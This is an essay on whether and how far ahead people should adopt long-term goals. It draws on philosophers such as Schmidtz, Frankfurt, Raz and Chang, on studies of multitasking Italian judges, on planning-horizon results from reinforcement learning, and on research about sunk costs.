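Schmidtz adds the last step because the will to survive can weaken. If Ulysses expected the Sirens to take away his desire for broccoli, he would just plan to eat something else. If he expected them to take away his desire to live, he would tie himself to the mast. Schmidtz thinks the desire to survive leads people to protect that desire in a similar way, by finding something to survive for. For example, a young woman who wants only to stay alive finds that this doesn't hold her interest, so she takes up medicine, partly to have a reason to live. At forty she wants to stay alive, and looks after her health, so that she can go on operating.

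Schmidtz admits that this is a circle but says it isn't a vicious one because "the links have empirical content". In other words, it is a matter of fact whether having things to live for helps people survive, and whether they need to survive to pursue them. He also claims that anyone who has justified every link has justified the whole chain.

Neither claim seems right as it stands. Suppose a man works only to pay for his car and keeps the car only to get to work. The job does pay for the car, and the car does get him to work. But if he gets nothing else from either, he could give up both and lose nothing. Each is justified only if the other is, so together they give him no reason to keep either.

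Unlike the commuter, Kate has a final end, because she cares about surgery for its own sake. This would give her life a point even if surgery did nothing to help her survive, so the fact that it also helps her survive adds little.

Schmidtz has a better defence. He compares starting points to launching pads, which a rocket leaves behind, rather than to foundations, which continue to support a building. On this reading, Kate's reasoning isn't circular. She looks for a career at sixteen because she wants something to live for, and she takes care of herself at forty because she wants to operate. Neither reason depends on itself, and she had a reason for each choice when she made it. But her first choice still depended on something she just happened to want. Schmidtz is arguing here against Bernard Williams, who thought that at least one reason always "holds itself up", and Williams appears to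 be right about that first choice.

Frankfurt also questions whether people need projects to value survival. Williams had said that a person's projects give him a reason to go on living, and Frankfurt replies that this "has it backward" except for people who are seriously depressed. Most people love being alive, presumably because of natural selection, and don't need a reason to. They want worthwhile projects because they are going to go on living and would prefer not to be bored. We accept that a man has a reason to fight off an attacker without knowing anything about his projects.

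If Frankfurt is right, people simply want to survive, and the goals they adopt don't become their reason for wanting to. Schmidtz can reply that he needs only a weaker claim, that people's will to live grows stronger when they have more to live for. Researchers could test this, though Schmidtz relies on everyday observation. He also says that another basic desire, such as the desire to be happy or to avoid boredom, could lead people to adopt goals just as well. People become happy by pursuing things they care about for their own sake, because otherwise success would give them nothing to be happy about.

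Almost everyone wants to be happy, to have someone to love or to avoid being bored, and any of these desires gives a person a reason to acquire final ends. The reason isn't circular, because she has the desire before she has the ends, so it matters less whether the chain of justification forms a closed loop. Someone could still ask her to justify wanting to be happy, but they could ask the same of a person who pursues only short-term goals.

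### Would any absorbing end do?

Schmidtz says that an end gives people something to live for to the extent that pursuing it feels important to them. He suggests some ways to tell better ends from worse ones, although any obsession may seem to qualify because the test is a feeling. Suppose Bob regards being high on drugs as good in itself. Pursuing this would make him less able to pursue anything else, and less inclined to care. Other people also couldn't depend on him, and Schmidtz thinks nothing does more to convince people that what they do is worth doing than having others depend on them.

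The other cases concern people's talents and what their choices do to them. Kate likes playing jazz guitar, but all her friends find her playing intolerable, so it will never make her feel competent the way surgery does. A chess grandmaster may be satisfied with chess only because he has lost the ability to care about anything else. If so, he might have had more to live for had he chosen differently, and he will have nothing if he ever tires of chess. Schmidtz is cautious about this example, since single-mindedness sometimes turns out well. The mathematician Paul Erdős had no family, job or home and lived out of a suitcase, but he published about fifteen hundred papers and lived to eighty-three.

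These considerations count against ends that harm the person who has them, but not against ends that harm others. A gifted forger, for example, has difficult work that suits his talents and a gang that depends on him. Schmidtz wouldn't have to approve of forgery, because he says he is explaining how *choosing* an end can be rational, not whether the end itself is. But then his argument gives the forger no reason to choose something better, unless forgery will leave the forger himself with less to live for.

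Frankfurt does rule out some ends. Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no mistake in logic, but he says that anyone who had it would be crazy. He calls such a person *volitionally irrational*, meaning willing to choose things that people ordinarily couldn't bring themselves to choose. In this sense, no rational person wants death, disability or misery for its own sake. Neither the forger nor Rawls's grass-counter wants any of these, so Frankfurt's limits still allow wicked and trivial ends.

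Having something to live for also does not require a few large goals. Schmidtz points out that ending world hunger is more important than coaching children's football, but a coach may feel responsible and successful while someone trying to end world hunger feels only overwhelmed and frustrated. When goals become too important, he says, they "swallow one's life rather than give it meaning". Goals can also be too easy. People who build model ships want a beautiful ship, but they would lose interest if it took only a moment to assemble. The best size for a goal is therefore somewhere in between and depends on the person.

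Schmidtz similarly argues that having more goals gives a person more to live for, as long as she has time for them. But he adds that some people are so afraid of being idle that they take on too much and race between projects without putting their heart into any. This is a reason to have fewer goals than the most one can manage, which for many people will still be several.

There is more support here for lasting attachments. People grow into an end gradually, so someone has little time to become devoted to a goal she finishes in a month. Kate's work in surgery and her marriage give her so much to live for partly because she no longer asks how much they give her. But someone can have a lasting attachment without planning far ahead, like a runner who races for forty years and plans only the next race.

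Frankfurt wants people's desires to have a unity over time, which he thinks comes from caring about things. Moran sees why a person's desires should be coherent enough not to defeat one another, but he isn't sure why they need more unity than that. People have large and small desires, both short-term and long-term. A man may love both Schubert and the blues singer John Lee Hooker, and take pride in his job while dreaming of a different life. If he can do this without constant conflict, it isn't obvious what he would gain by making his desires more unified.

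### Can a decision create a reason?

A quicker way out of the dilemma is to claim that deciding on a goal gives a person a reason to pursue it. The woman could then take up her town history for no reason, but would have one once she had decided. Bratman rejected this idea, and so did the philosopher John Broome in *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2001). If it were true, people could make any action rational, however pointless, merely by deciding to do it. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, after the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

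In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, the philosopher Joseph Raz (2005) gives the example of a would-be murderer, who can't create a reason to poison his victim just by making the murder his goal. In his reply, *Instrumental Rationality*, David Sobel (2005) adds that if adopting a goal always gave people a reason to pursue it, nobody could adopt a goal they had no reason to pursue.

Yet having a goal must make some difference. If the murderer knows he needs poison and forgets to buy any, he has made a mistake, even though it's good that he forgot. Broome explains the mistake as an inconsistency, which the murderer could correct just as well by giving up the murder. Raz says the man isn't deliberating as he should. Neither explanation implies that he had a reason to buy the poison.

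According to Raz, reasons come from what is valuable, whether or not anyone has made it a goal. He imagines Annabel, who has a two-year-old child but cares only about her career. She has a reason to feed the child, and therefore to buy food, although feeding the child isn't one of her goals. Raz thinks the same is true of worthwhile things that nobody is obliged to do. Annabel could spend her free time reading Conrad's *Lord Jim* or a novel by Hardy, or watching the films of Orson Welles. She has a reason to do each of these before she chooses between them.

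This suggests another answer to the dilemma. The woman may have a reason to write the history simply because it would be a good thing to have written, even if she doesn't yet care about it and hasn't decided to do it. Frankfurt can't accept this, because he thinks nothing is important to a person unless it affects something she cares about. The case of Annabel and her child makes his view hard to believe. If Annabel cares about nothing that the child's hunger would affect, he has to say that the hunger gives her no reason to feed the child.

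But if Raz is right, people have reasons to do far more than they have time for. Writing a town history, learning the cello and racing for forty years would all be valuable, and the woman has a reason to do any of them. So Raz can explain why it would make sense for her to adopt a long-term goal, but not why she should prefer it to a series of shorter ones.

Raz also explains how choosing can change Kate's reasons without bootstrapping. Suppose a man has time to see only one film, and films A and B are equally worth seeing. He has a reason to buy a ticket for either. Raz holds that an intention to see A is not itself a reason to see it. But if the man buys a ticket for A, he has a better reason to see A, because he can now walk straight in. Many steps towards a long-term goal are like buying the ticket. After four years of medical school, Kate is much closer to being a surgeon than to being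 an architect, and this gives her a reason to continue that doesn't come from her decision alone.

The American philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* that a person can create reasons by an act of will. Suppose Harry can't afford a theatre ticket. A woman has no special reason to buy him one if he is only the barista who makes her coffee, but she does if she has committed herself to him as her partner. She may then even have a reason to give him one of her kidneys. According to Chang, when the woman commits herself to Harry, she *wills* that his interests be reasons for her, and in the right conditions this makes them reasons.

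A person can make a commitment, in Chang's sense, on her own, whereas a promise requires someone else to accept it. She can commit herself to another person without his knowing, or to writing a book without telling anyone. She doesn't even have to decide consciously, and may just find after some years that most of her plans include that person.

This sounds a lot like bootstrapping, but Chang limits it. In her wider theory, *hybrid voluntarism*, only some reasons come from the will, and people can create them this way only when the reasons they already have don't settle what to do. She notes that someone can commit himself to serial murder, but the reasons against murder settle that question, so his commitment gives him no reason to kill anyone. If the town history and the cello are both worthwhile, and neither is clearly better, the woman can commit herself to the history and so gain a new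 reason to spend Saturday in the archive.

In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, the philosopher Adrian Piper criticizes Frankfurt in a way that might also apply to Chang. In his early work, Frankfurt said that people judge their desires by further desires about which ones to act on. Someone could then ask what makes those further desires right, and so on forever. Frankfurt thought that a person could end the series without being arbitrary by identifying decisively with one of her desires. Piper answers that nobody can just decide that no questions remain. If it is reasonable to ask whether the woman should want to write the history, it is still reasonable after she has firmly made up her mind.

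Chang's limits are some protection against this, because a person creates reasons only after her existing ones have failed to settle the choice. But a sceptic could grant that the woman now has a strong inclination to go to the archive and still ask why it should count as a reason. Raz could explain much of the difference without appealing to an act of will. If the woman has told the librarian to expect her and has learned to read old handwriting, those facts give her reasons to go.

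Even if Chang is right, the new reasons exist only after the woman commits. They can guide how she spends her Saturday, but they don't show that she should have taken on a ten-year project. Chang says that someone with a range of possible projects may not be rationally required to commit to one over the others, or to any. So a person who commits to a town history and a neighbour who commits to nothing may both be fully rational.

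A person can still go wrong by failing to adopt a goal that she believes she should adopt. Raz thinks chronic ditherers make the same mistake whether they put off choosing a goal or put off taking the means to one they have. Sobel replies that those who put off choosing may be failing to pursue a goal they already have, such as not wasting time. If so, they have an ordinary means-end reason to pick a goal.

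### Dangers that take years to reduce

The commenter who answered Perplexed on LessWrong defended large goals without trying to show that they are good for the people who have them. Perplexed had worried that someone with large goals might become a danger to the rest of humankind, so he evidently thought such dangers were worth avoiding. The commenter inferred that he should also want to reduce other dangers to humankind. Some of these take more than a day's work to reduce measurably, and a person who never looks beyond the day will never start that work. The commenter concluded that it is a good idea to have larger goals.

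Suppose that developing a vaccine takes 500 days of work and does no good until it is finished, when it is worth 5,000 units. A pleasant day off is worth 1 unit. Someone who decides each morning based only on what she can achieve by that evening will take all 500 days off and end up with 500 units, even though she would have preferred the 5,000 she could have had by finishing the vaccine.

This argument isn't circular, because the woman already cares about the disease before she adopts the goal of developing a vaccine. The goal is only a means, but that is enough to justify adopting it. Likewise, anyone who already wants something that takes years to achieve, such as a garden with mature trees, has a reason to plan years ahead.

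One weak point is the step from not being a danger oneself to reducing other dangers. Many people think they must not push anyone into a river but don't think they must spend their free time preventing drownings. Perplexed could consistently want to avoid becoming a megalomaniac without wanting to devote himself to protecting humankind from other dangers.

Long projects also don't require everyone who contributes to them to have long-term goals. Somebody has to plan the 500 days, but not everyone who works on the vaccine has to share the plan. A technician may take the job because she enjoys laboratory work and wants the regular pay. A man who cares about the disease can give money to research on it every month and spend his time on swims and dinners, so that his long-term concern takes up very little of his life. And as Schmidtz said about world hunger, people who take on too important a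 goal may be overwhelmed and achieve less than they would have with a smaller one.

The argument gives a man no reason to adopt a long-term goal if he doesn't care about the disease or anything else that takes longer than a day. Raz would say that he has a reason to help anyway, just as Annabel has a reason to feed her child. Frankfurt would say that he doesn't, unless helping would serve something else he cares about. But even if Raz is right, the man's reason is that people will otherwise fall ill. If the disease could be prevented in an afternoon, he would have the same reason to spend the afternoon on it, but no longer any reason to spend the 500 days.

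## How many goals, and how far ahead?

A person who has reasons to adopt goals still has to decide how many to pursue at once and how long each should take. The reasons for having fewer goals differ from the reasons for having shorter-term ones.

### Doing things in turn

Suppose a woman wants to restore a boat, write a guide to the local footpaths and catalogue her late father's photographs. Each project will take four months of her working time. If she does them in turn, she finishes them at the end of months 4, 8 and 12, so the average wait is eight months. If she gives each of them a third of every week, she finishes all three close to the end of month 12. Doing them in turn takes the same amount of work, but she finishes two of the projects much earlier and the last one no later.

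If she has *n* projects that each take a time *L* and does them in turn, she finishes them at *L*, 2*L* and so on up to *nL*, an average of (*n* + 1)*L*/2. If she works on them all in small slices, she finishes them all at about *nL*. Doing them in turn therefore cuts the average wait by a quarter with two projects and by 45 per cent with ten, though never by as much as half.

The economists Coviello, Ichino and Persico (2014), in *Time Allocation and Task Juggling*, studied what happens when new projects keep arriving. Their worker divides her effort equally among all the projects she has started. Say she could finish *c* projects a year if she never had more open than she needed to keep busy. If she instead starts *s* projects a year, the number she finishes, *f*, satisfies

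*f*/*c* − ln *f* = *s*/*c* − ln *s*, with *f* smaller than *s*.

A woman who could finish 10 projects a year but starts 15 will therefore finish only about 6. The rest of her effort goes into a pile of half-done work that grows by about nine projects a year. She never catches up, whereas juggling only delayed the woman in the boat example, because that woman eventually stopped starting new projects.

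Coviello and colleagues suggest that people often work on many projects at once because others press them to. When several homeowners have hired the same builder, each gains by nagging him to start on their house, but each house he starts delays the others. In their model, some clients will nag however unpleasant they find it. The builder also has less reason to work hard, since an extra hour spread over many houses brings none of them much closer to completion. A person with many goals can be in the same position if an editor, a choir and a brother with a leaking roof are all waiting for her.

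### The Italian judges

Judges are a good test of this because they have many cases and can choose how many to keep open. Coviello and colleagues studied 21 judges in the Milan labour court between 2000 and 2005. The average judge's open cases rose from about 150 to more than 300, and the time from first hearing to completion also rose. The equation fitted the judges' figures closely.

Slow judges may just end up with more open cases, so a good fit doesn't show that juggling made them slow. In a companion study, *The Inefficiency of Worker Time Use*, Coviello, Ichino and Persico (2015) compared judges who received the same workload. The court assigns cases by lottery, so a judge may have more cases open at once only because she happened to draw difficult ones. Coviello and his colleagues used this luck to estimate the effect of juggling by itself, and found that it lowered productivity substantially.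 According to a summary in *Multitasking, Multiarmed Bandits, and the Italian Judiciary* (Bray, Coviello and colleagues, 2016), opening 1 per cent more cases at once made cases last about 2 per cent longer.

Some Italian judges replied that they couldn't work on fewer cases at once even if they wanted to. Bray and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in the Roman labour court of appeals, where most cases need two or three hearings. Judges there had been booking one hearing at a time, so after each hearing the case went to the back of the queue. The next hearing was usually about nine months later, by which time the judge had seen more than 500 other cases and forgotten this one. Six judges switched to estimating how many hearings a new case would need and booking them all at the start, about six weeks apart.

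The researchers followed these six judges and 44 others from five years before the change to three years after it. The two groups had been completing cases at the same rate. Afterwards the six completed 11 per cent more than the others, and their cases took 111 days less, a reduction of 12 per cent. They don't seem to have achieved this by being careless, since parties appealed against their decisions slightly less often than before, relative to the other judges' decisions. This is better evidence than supports most advice about concentration, although there were only six judges, and the researchers had convinced them that the new method would work, which may have made them keener.

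None of this is a reason to have few goals over a lifetime. The six judges got through more cases than their colleagues. The woman with the boat can go on to thirty other projects, and she will enjoy each of them sooner if she does them in turn. The judges kept about six weeks' worth of cases open, rather than just one case, because lawyers need about six weeks to prepare between hearings and the judges would otherwise have been idle.

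### When several goals at once are better

One good reason to have more than one project is that you can work on one while waiting on another. If the varnish on the boat takes a week to dry, the woman should spend the week on the photographs. Another reason is variety. Bray and colleagues cite research on bankers who were more productive when their work changed from day to day.

A less obvious reason is that the chance of finishing can rise as one works. In the Roman court, the first hearing settled 29 per cent of cases. Of the cases still open each time, the second hearing settled 37 per cent, the third 45 per cent and the fourth 50 per cent. It therefore made sense for the judge to stay with a case she had already heard, because it was more likely than a new one to end at its next hearing. Bray and colleagues show that if the chance falls instead, and the judge forgets nothing, she should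 spread her hearings across many cases.

The chance of success can fall after each failed attempt when some tasks are much harder than others and nobody can tell which in advance. Suppose a mathematician has a list of unsolved problems. Half of them are beyond her, and she has a 50 per cent chance of solving any of the others in a month's work. Her chance of solving a new problem in the first month is therefore 25 per cent. If she fails, the probability that the problem is within her reach drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and her chance in the second month is only about 17 per cent, so she should try another problem. It makes sense to stay with a large goal that consists mainly of known work, like cataloguing photographs, but the risk that a goal is impossible can be a reason to pursue several at once.

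The boat example also assumes that a project is worth nothing until it is finished. This is true of an unfinished boat, but hardly of a garden, a friendship or the cello, which people enjoy all along. Some goals also can't be postponed. A father can't leave attending to his children until he has finished his career, because they will have left home by then. So the argument for doing things in turn applies mainly to what Setiya calls telic activities, and only to those that can be postponed.

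If projects differ in length, finishing the short ones first reduces the average wait. Someone with a two-month project and a ten-month project waits an average of (2 + 12)/2 = 7 months for each if they start with the short one, and (10 + 12)/2 = 11 months if they start with the long one. Starting with the long one makes sense only if having it a month sooner is worth more than five times as much to them as having the short one a month sooner. This seems to favour short goals slightly, but new small tasks turn up every week, and someone who always does them first may never begin the long project.

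### When the world changes, or the planner does

Whether ten years is too long for a project doesn't depend on whether someone does it first, last or alone. A long plan depends on beliefs about how things will turn out and what will be worth having then, and both kinds of belief can be wrong.

Pendlebury lists things that shape people's lives but that they can neither predict nor control, such as whom they meet, how others treat them in a crisis, their health, and the economy. Larmore is more concerned about values. People learn what is good partly from experience, so they are bound to discover goods they couldn't have planned for. Slote adds that wisdom tends to come too late, because people learn how they should have arranged their lives by making mistakes.

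Some ancient philosophers answered the first worry by advising people to want only what bad luck can't take away. The Stoics recommended virtue and the Epicureans recommended tranquillity. Mintoff thinks this safety requires giving up much that makes life good. Epicurus advised against sexual passion, wealth and involvement in public life, and thought people needed little more than bread and water. These goals aren't very safe either, since the Stoics themselves admitted that hardly anyone becomes a sage.

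Mintoff himself replies that societies exist partly to make life predictable. Someone in a stable society can choose from a stock of ready-made lives, such as being a nurse or a parent of three, and can find out a good deal about them from relatives, friends and people who already lead them. Doctors, police forces and agreements between people protect her from many of the things on Pendlebury's list, though not all. She also doesn't have to work out from scratch what is valuable, because she has learned a good deal of it from her parents and the people around her.

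Mintoff calls this way of choosing *conservative reflection*. A person begins with the lives available to her and the values she grew up with, compares those lives as she would compare other options, and perhaps alters the one she picks a little to suit herself. A couple deciding whether to have children can't know in detail what being parents will be like. But they have been children, they have seen their friends become parents, and they know that most parents value it highly. They can decide sensibly now, even if they won't fully understand until later why the decision was a good one.

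Larmore thinks people may later wish they had followed a passion instead of being prudent, and may rightly blame themselves for their prudence. Mintoff agrees that they may wish this, but he doesn't think they should blame themselves, because a person who had to choose, and chose as skillfully as she could, did nothing wrong by failing to see further. He also thinks people more often regret having been carried away than having thought things over, but he offers no evidence.

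He concedes that long-term planning does little for people whose poverty or rigidly traditional society leaves them no choice. He says it also fails when social roles are changing fast or people no longer share values, and that a wise person can then only react to events. This is a big concession, because it is hard to know in advance which times will be stable. A boy apprenticed to a typesetter in 1960 could have asked older men what the trade was like, and they would have truthfully described a job that computers would take over before he retired.

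Ready-made lives are also the ones that many people have already led, so they give much better guidance to a future surgeon than to a woman who wants to found a new kind of school. If Mintoff is right, planning far ahead is safest for fairly ordinary ambitions, but people who recommend big goals may have less ordinary ones in mind.

### What a small monthly risk does

The more likely such changes are, the more they should count against a long project. A simple model gives some idea of how likely they are.

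A woman can spend 60 months writing one history of her town, or five months writing each of twelve pamphlets about it. In each month of work, a project has a 1 per cent chance of becoming worthless, perhaps because somebody else publishes first or she stops caring about the subject. The history's chance of surviving is 0.99^60, or about 0.55, and each pamphlet's is 0.99^5, or about 0.95.

Suppose first that she always works to the end, whether or not the project is ruined. She can then expect either 0.55 histories or 12 × 0.95 = 11.4 pamphlets from the same five years. The two choices are equally good if the history is worth about 0.951 ÷ 0.547 = 1.74 times as much as all twelve pamphlets together.

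Suppose that she notices at once when a project is ruined, drops it and starts another of the same kind. A history that fails in its third month then wastes three months instead of sixty. An attempt at a history lasts on average (1 − 0.547) ÷ 0.01 = 45.3 months, and 54.7 per cent of attempts succeed, so she completes one history every 45.3 ÷ 0.547 = 82.8 months on average. By the same reasoning, she completes a pamphlet about every 5.15 months. She could therefore write 16.1 pamphlets in the time it takes to complete one history, so the history has to be worth 16.1 pamphlets, which is 1.34 times as much as twelve.

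The result depends a great deal on the monthly risk:

| Monthly risk of ruin | Chance that 60 months of work succeed | Chance that 5 months of work succeed | Value the long project needs, relative to twelve short ones, if she always works to the end | The same, if she drops ruined projects at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.74 | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.15 |
| 1% | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.74 | 1.34 |
| 3% | 0.16 | 0.86 | 5.34 | 2.64 |

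At a risk of half a per cent a month, long-term goals are easy to defend, since a really good history could easily be worth 15 per cent more than a dozen pamphlets. At 3 per cent, which might describe the unstable times that Mintoff sets aside, few projects could make up for the risk. Many people find ruined projects hard to drop, so for them the true figure probably lies somewhere between the last two columns.

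The model assumes that the risk is the same every month and for both kinds of project, and that it ends when the project does. It also assumes that nothing can be saved from a ruined project and that an unfinished one has no value. Finally, it assumes that the woman doesn't mind when in the five years she gets the benefits and, in the version where she drops ruined projects, that she always has another equally good one ready.

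Changing these assumptions can favor either the long project or the short ones. If the history and the pamphlets would both lose their value when the town's residents lost interest in the past, finishing early protects the pamphlets less than the model implies. If she would need a year to find another subject worth a whole book, the history looks worse. The assumption about unfinished work probably matters most. If she writes the history as twelve chapters that could each stand alone as a pamphlet, and the project fails in month 33, she still has six of them. A long project made of separately useful parts is hardly riskier than a series of short ones, so people can often pursue long-term goals in an uncertain world by dividing the work this way.

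### Expecting to stay the same

To use a model like this, a person has to estimate how likely she is to stop caring about her goal. There is some evidence that people underestimate this.

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The paper compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both concern the decade between 30 and 40. At every age, people expected to change less than people ten years older said they had. People seem to think that they have changed a lot in the past but will change little from now on.

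The mistake can cost money. In one of the studies, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band play in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play now.

Critics have doubted the method because the older people may have exaggerated how much they had changed. The psychologists could check this for personality, using another survey that had measured the same people twice, about a decade apart. The measured changes were close to the remembered ones. They had no such check for values, which matter more for long-term goals.

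Another criticism is statistical. Suppose a man rates his love of adventure at 5 out of 7, and thinks it equally likely to be 4 or 6 in ten years. If he has to predict it with a single number, his best answer is 5. He will appear to predict no change, although he is certain his score will change. This could explain part of the gap without any illusion, at least where people had to predict their future scores. It doesn't explain the price of the concert tickets as well, since someone who expected his tastes to change, even without knowing how, would have no reason to pay extra for today's favourite.

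So the size of the illusion is uncertain, especially for the deep concerns that lead people to take on ten-year projects. People may lose a taste in bands much more easily than a love of their town. But if there is an error, it makes long-term goals look safer than they are.

### The nobleman's promise

Some people do expect their values to change, and try to keep the change from undoing their plans. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists and that the man asking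 is only his corrupted later self.

Years later he does ask. His wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man she loved, and that this middle-aged landowner has no power to release her from it. Parfit uses the case to show how natural it can be to treat someone's earlier and later selves almost as different people. If they are, the younger man used the promise to govern someone else rather than himself.

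In *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, the legal scholar Aditi Bagchi gives the older man's side more weight than it usually gets. She argues that people keep thinking after they commit themselves, and should, because they never had complete information. Promises favor a person's earlier values over later ones. A change of mind looks sudden and fickle to other people, but the reasons for it may have been building up for years.

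Bagchi argues that even careful people build exits into their promises only for the doubts they already have. A promisor who is sure of herself won't add conditions, and "I promise, unless I change my mind" is barely a promise. If Quoidbach and his colleagues are right, the problem is worse, because the people who most need an exit don't expect to use it.

Whether the nobleman is right to bind himself seems to depend on why he would later change his mind. If years of managing land would convince him that dividing the estates would leave the peasants hungry, he should not stop his older self from acting on that belief. If he would merely get used to being rich, his younger self has the better judgment. But even then the older man will probably say that experience changed his mind, and the younger man has to decide before he can hear the older man's reasons.

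Also, his method works for very few long-term goals. Giving away land takes one signature and needs no help from his later self. But no document can make a woman of forty finish a book she stopped believing in at thirty-five, because she has to do the writing herself, for reasons she has at the time. Someone who expects her values to change therefore does better to choose goals she will probably still want however her values change, such as health, savings, and skills with many uses, or goals she will reach before the change. Millgram's point that people outgrow whole ways of life suggests the same thing.

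### Planning less far than one cares

A result from machine learning shows that it can be a mistake for someone to plan as far ahead as she cares, even if her values won't change and she cares about the distant future exactly as much as the present.

The result concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns to choose actions that bring it rewards. At each step, the program's current state and the action it takes determine its reward and the probability of each possible next state. Researchers set how far ahead the program looks with a number γ between 0 and 1. A reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* of its full value, so only rewards within roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, called the effective horizon, make much difference. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, and a reward 50 steps away keeps about 60 per cent of its value. With γ = 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps, and the same reward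 keeps only about half of 1 per cent.

If a program has an exact model of its surroundings, looking less far ahead saves computing time but can make its choices worse, never better. Jiang, Singh and Tewari studied how much worse the choices can get in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. But programs usually have to estimate the model from limited experience. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that a program can then do better by planning with a shorter horizon, even when the researchers judge the outcome by the long one.

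The reason is a form of *overfitting*, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. The further ahead a program looks, the more strategies could come out best, and the more likely it is that one of them seems excellent only because of an error in the program's model.

An everyday example has the same structure. A woman can take a short job that she knows is worth 50 to her, or one of 20 long projects that are really worth 40 each. Her estimate of each long project is equally likely to be 20 too high or 20 too low. The chance that at least one of them looks worth 60 is 1 − 0.5^20, which is more than 99.999 per cent. So if she considers every option and takes the one that looks best, she will nearly always end up with 40, whereas she would get 50 if she refused to look that far ahead.

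A short horizon can also be a mistake, because if the long projects were really worth 70 each, she would miss them. Which mistake is worse depends on how good her information is. *POMRL* (2022), a later paper on planning with learned models, measures the combined loss from both mistakes and defines the best horizon as the one that minimizes it. In its simulations, the best horizon grew as the program gathered more data. It also grew, with the same small amount of data, when the program gave more weight to accurate prior information about how its surroundings worked.

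This fits well with what Mintoff says about lives. In his account, young people experiment before they settle down, and the ready-made lives he recommends work like prior information. A medical student has little experience of her own, but she can plan ten years ahead because thousands of surgeons have trained before her. Someone trying to found a new kind of school has no such help and would do better to plan the first term and see how it goes.

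The comparison has limits. A person who knows that she overrates distant projects can lower her estimates instead of ignoring everything beyond a certain date. In the example, if she knew that long projects are usually worth about 40, she wouldn't trust an estimate of 60. Looking less far ahead is a crude correction, useful mainly when she doesn't know how large her errors are.

More recent systems still have this problem. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a program that plans a short sequence of actions, takes one step, observes what happens, and plans again. On four simulated control tasks, it did best when it planned 6 to 14 steps ahead. When it planned 20 steps ahead, its results on three of the four tasks were 8.8 to 85.8 per cent worse than at its normal setting of 6, because small errors in its predictions built up with each step. Planning that far also took three to nearly five times as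 long.

In these systems, how far ahead to plan is separate from the period over which success is judged. A program can repeatedly plan six steps ahead even when its goal is to do well over hundreds. Similarly, the woman who wants a history of her town can keep that aim for ten years while planning only the next few months at a time. A surgeon in training can't work this way, because at several points the best choice for the next few months would be to leave.

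## Sunk investment, commitment and when to give up

People who are halfway through something often say they can't stop because they have put too much into it. Economists call time, money or effort that can't be recovered a *sunk cost*, and their textbooks advise people to ignore it.

### What is left to spend and to gain

Suppose a woman expects a history of her town to take 1,000 hours, and expects the finished book to be worth as much to her as 1,500 hours of free time. After 600 hours she learns that someone else is about to publish a similar book, so hers will be worth only 300. If she works the remaining 400 hours, she will be 1,000 − 300 = 700 hours worse off than if she had never begun. If she stops now, she will be 600 hours worse off. Both totals include the 600 hours she has already worked, so those hours don't affect which choice is better. She should stop, because finishing would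 take another 400 hours and gain her the equivalent of only 300. Steele (1996) explains that the cost of an action is what a person gives up by taking it, so it always lies in the future.

If her book would still be worth 500 hours of work to her, she should finish it, even though it will have taken 1,000 hours in total. Her past work has reduced what remains to 400 hours. A neighbour who would value the same book equally but hasn't started shouldn't begin, because he would need to work all 1,000 hours. "I've already done 600 hours" is therefore a good argument for finishing if she means that only 400 are left, but not if she means that the 600 would otherwise be wasted.

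People can also make the opposite mistake and give up too early because of what they have already spent. Doody (2020), in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, discusses someone who buys an old house, planning to renovate and sell it, just before prices fall. Say he paid $200,000 and could now sell it as it is for $150,000. If he spends $60,000 on the renovation, he can sell it for $230,000, which leaves him with $170,000, so he should renovate. But he may notice that he would then have spent $260,000 on a house worth $230,000, and sell now to avoid putting more money into a losing project. Experiments by Chip Heath (1995) suggest that people do give up in cases like this.

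Past investment can also be evidence. Suppose the woman whose book is worth 500 works the 400 hours she thought she had left and finds that she has another 400 to go, and then the same thing happens again. If she believes each new estimate, she should always continue, and she may never finish. The hours she has already spent still don't count against continuing, but they show that her estimates are too low.

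*Moral Sunk Costs* raises a harder case, in which someone pursues a worthy goal by means that harm other people. Suppose he decides that the goal justifies at most 100 units of harm. He has now done 80 and achieved nothing, but he could succeed by doing 90 more. If only future harm counts, he may go ahead because 90 is within his limit, though the total will be 170. Many people would hesitate, because he can disregard his own lost hours, but it is less clear that he can disregard the harm he did to others.

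The standard argument against honouring sunk costs seems right for a person's own time and money. But it doesn't determine what may count as a benefit of finishing, and most defences of honouring sunk costs rely on this.

### Theatre tickets and a radar-proof aeroplane

In 1985 the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer reported an experiment with 60 people who came to buy season tickets at Ohio University's theatre. They randomly assigned each buyer to pay the full price of $15, or a discounted price of $13 or $8, so the three groups should have been about equally keen on the theatre. Over the first five plays of the season, people who paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those who paid $13 and 3.29 for those who paid $8. Over the last five plays, there was no reliable difference between the groups.

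Oddly, people who paid $13 went no more often than people who paid $8. If everyone had been trying to get their money's worth, the $13 group's attendance should have been closer to the $15 group's. Perhaps some people took any discount as a sign that the plays were hard to sell.

Still, other researchers have found the effect too. A large consortium led by Richard Klein (2014) asked more than 6,000 people to imagine that their favourite football team had an important game on a freezing day. People told that they had paid a lot for their ticket were more inclined to go than people told that a friend had given it to them. The difference was fairly small, about 0.3 of a standard deviation, and the choice was hypothetical. Nautilus reported that this was one of ten findings the consortium replicated. Stefan Roth, Thomas Robbert and Lennart Straus (2015) also found an effect on average in a meta-analysis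 of many earlier experiments.

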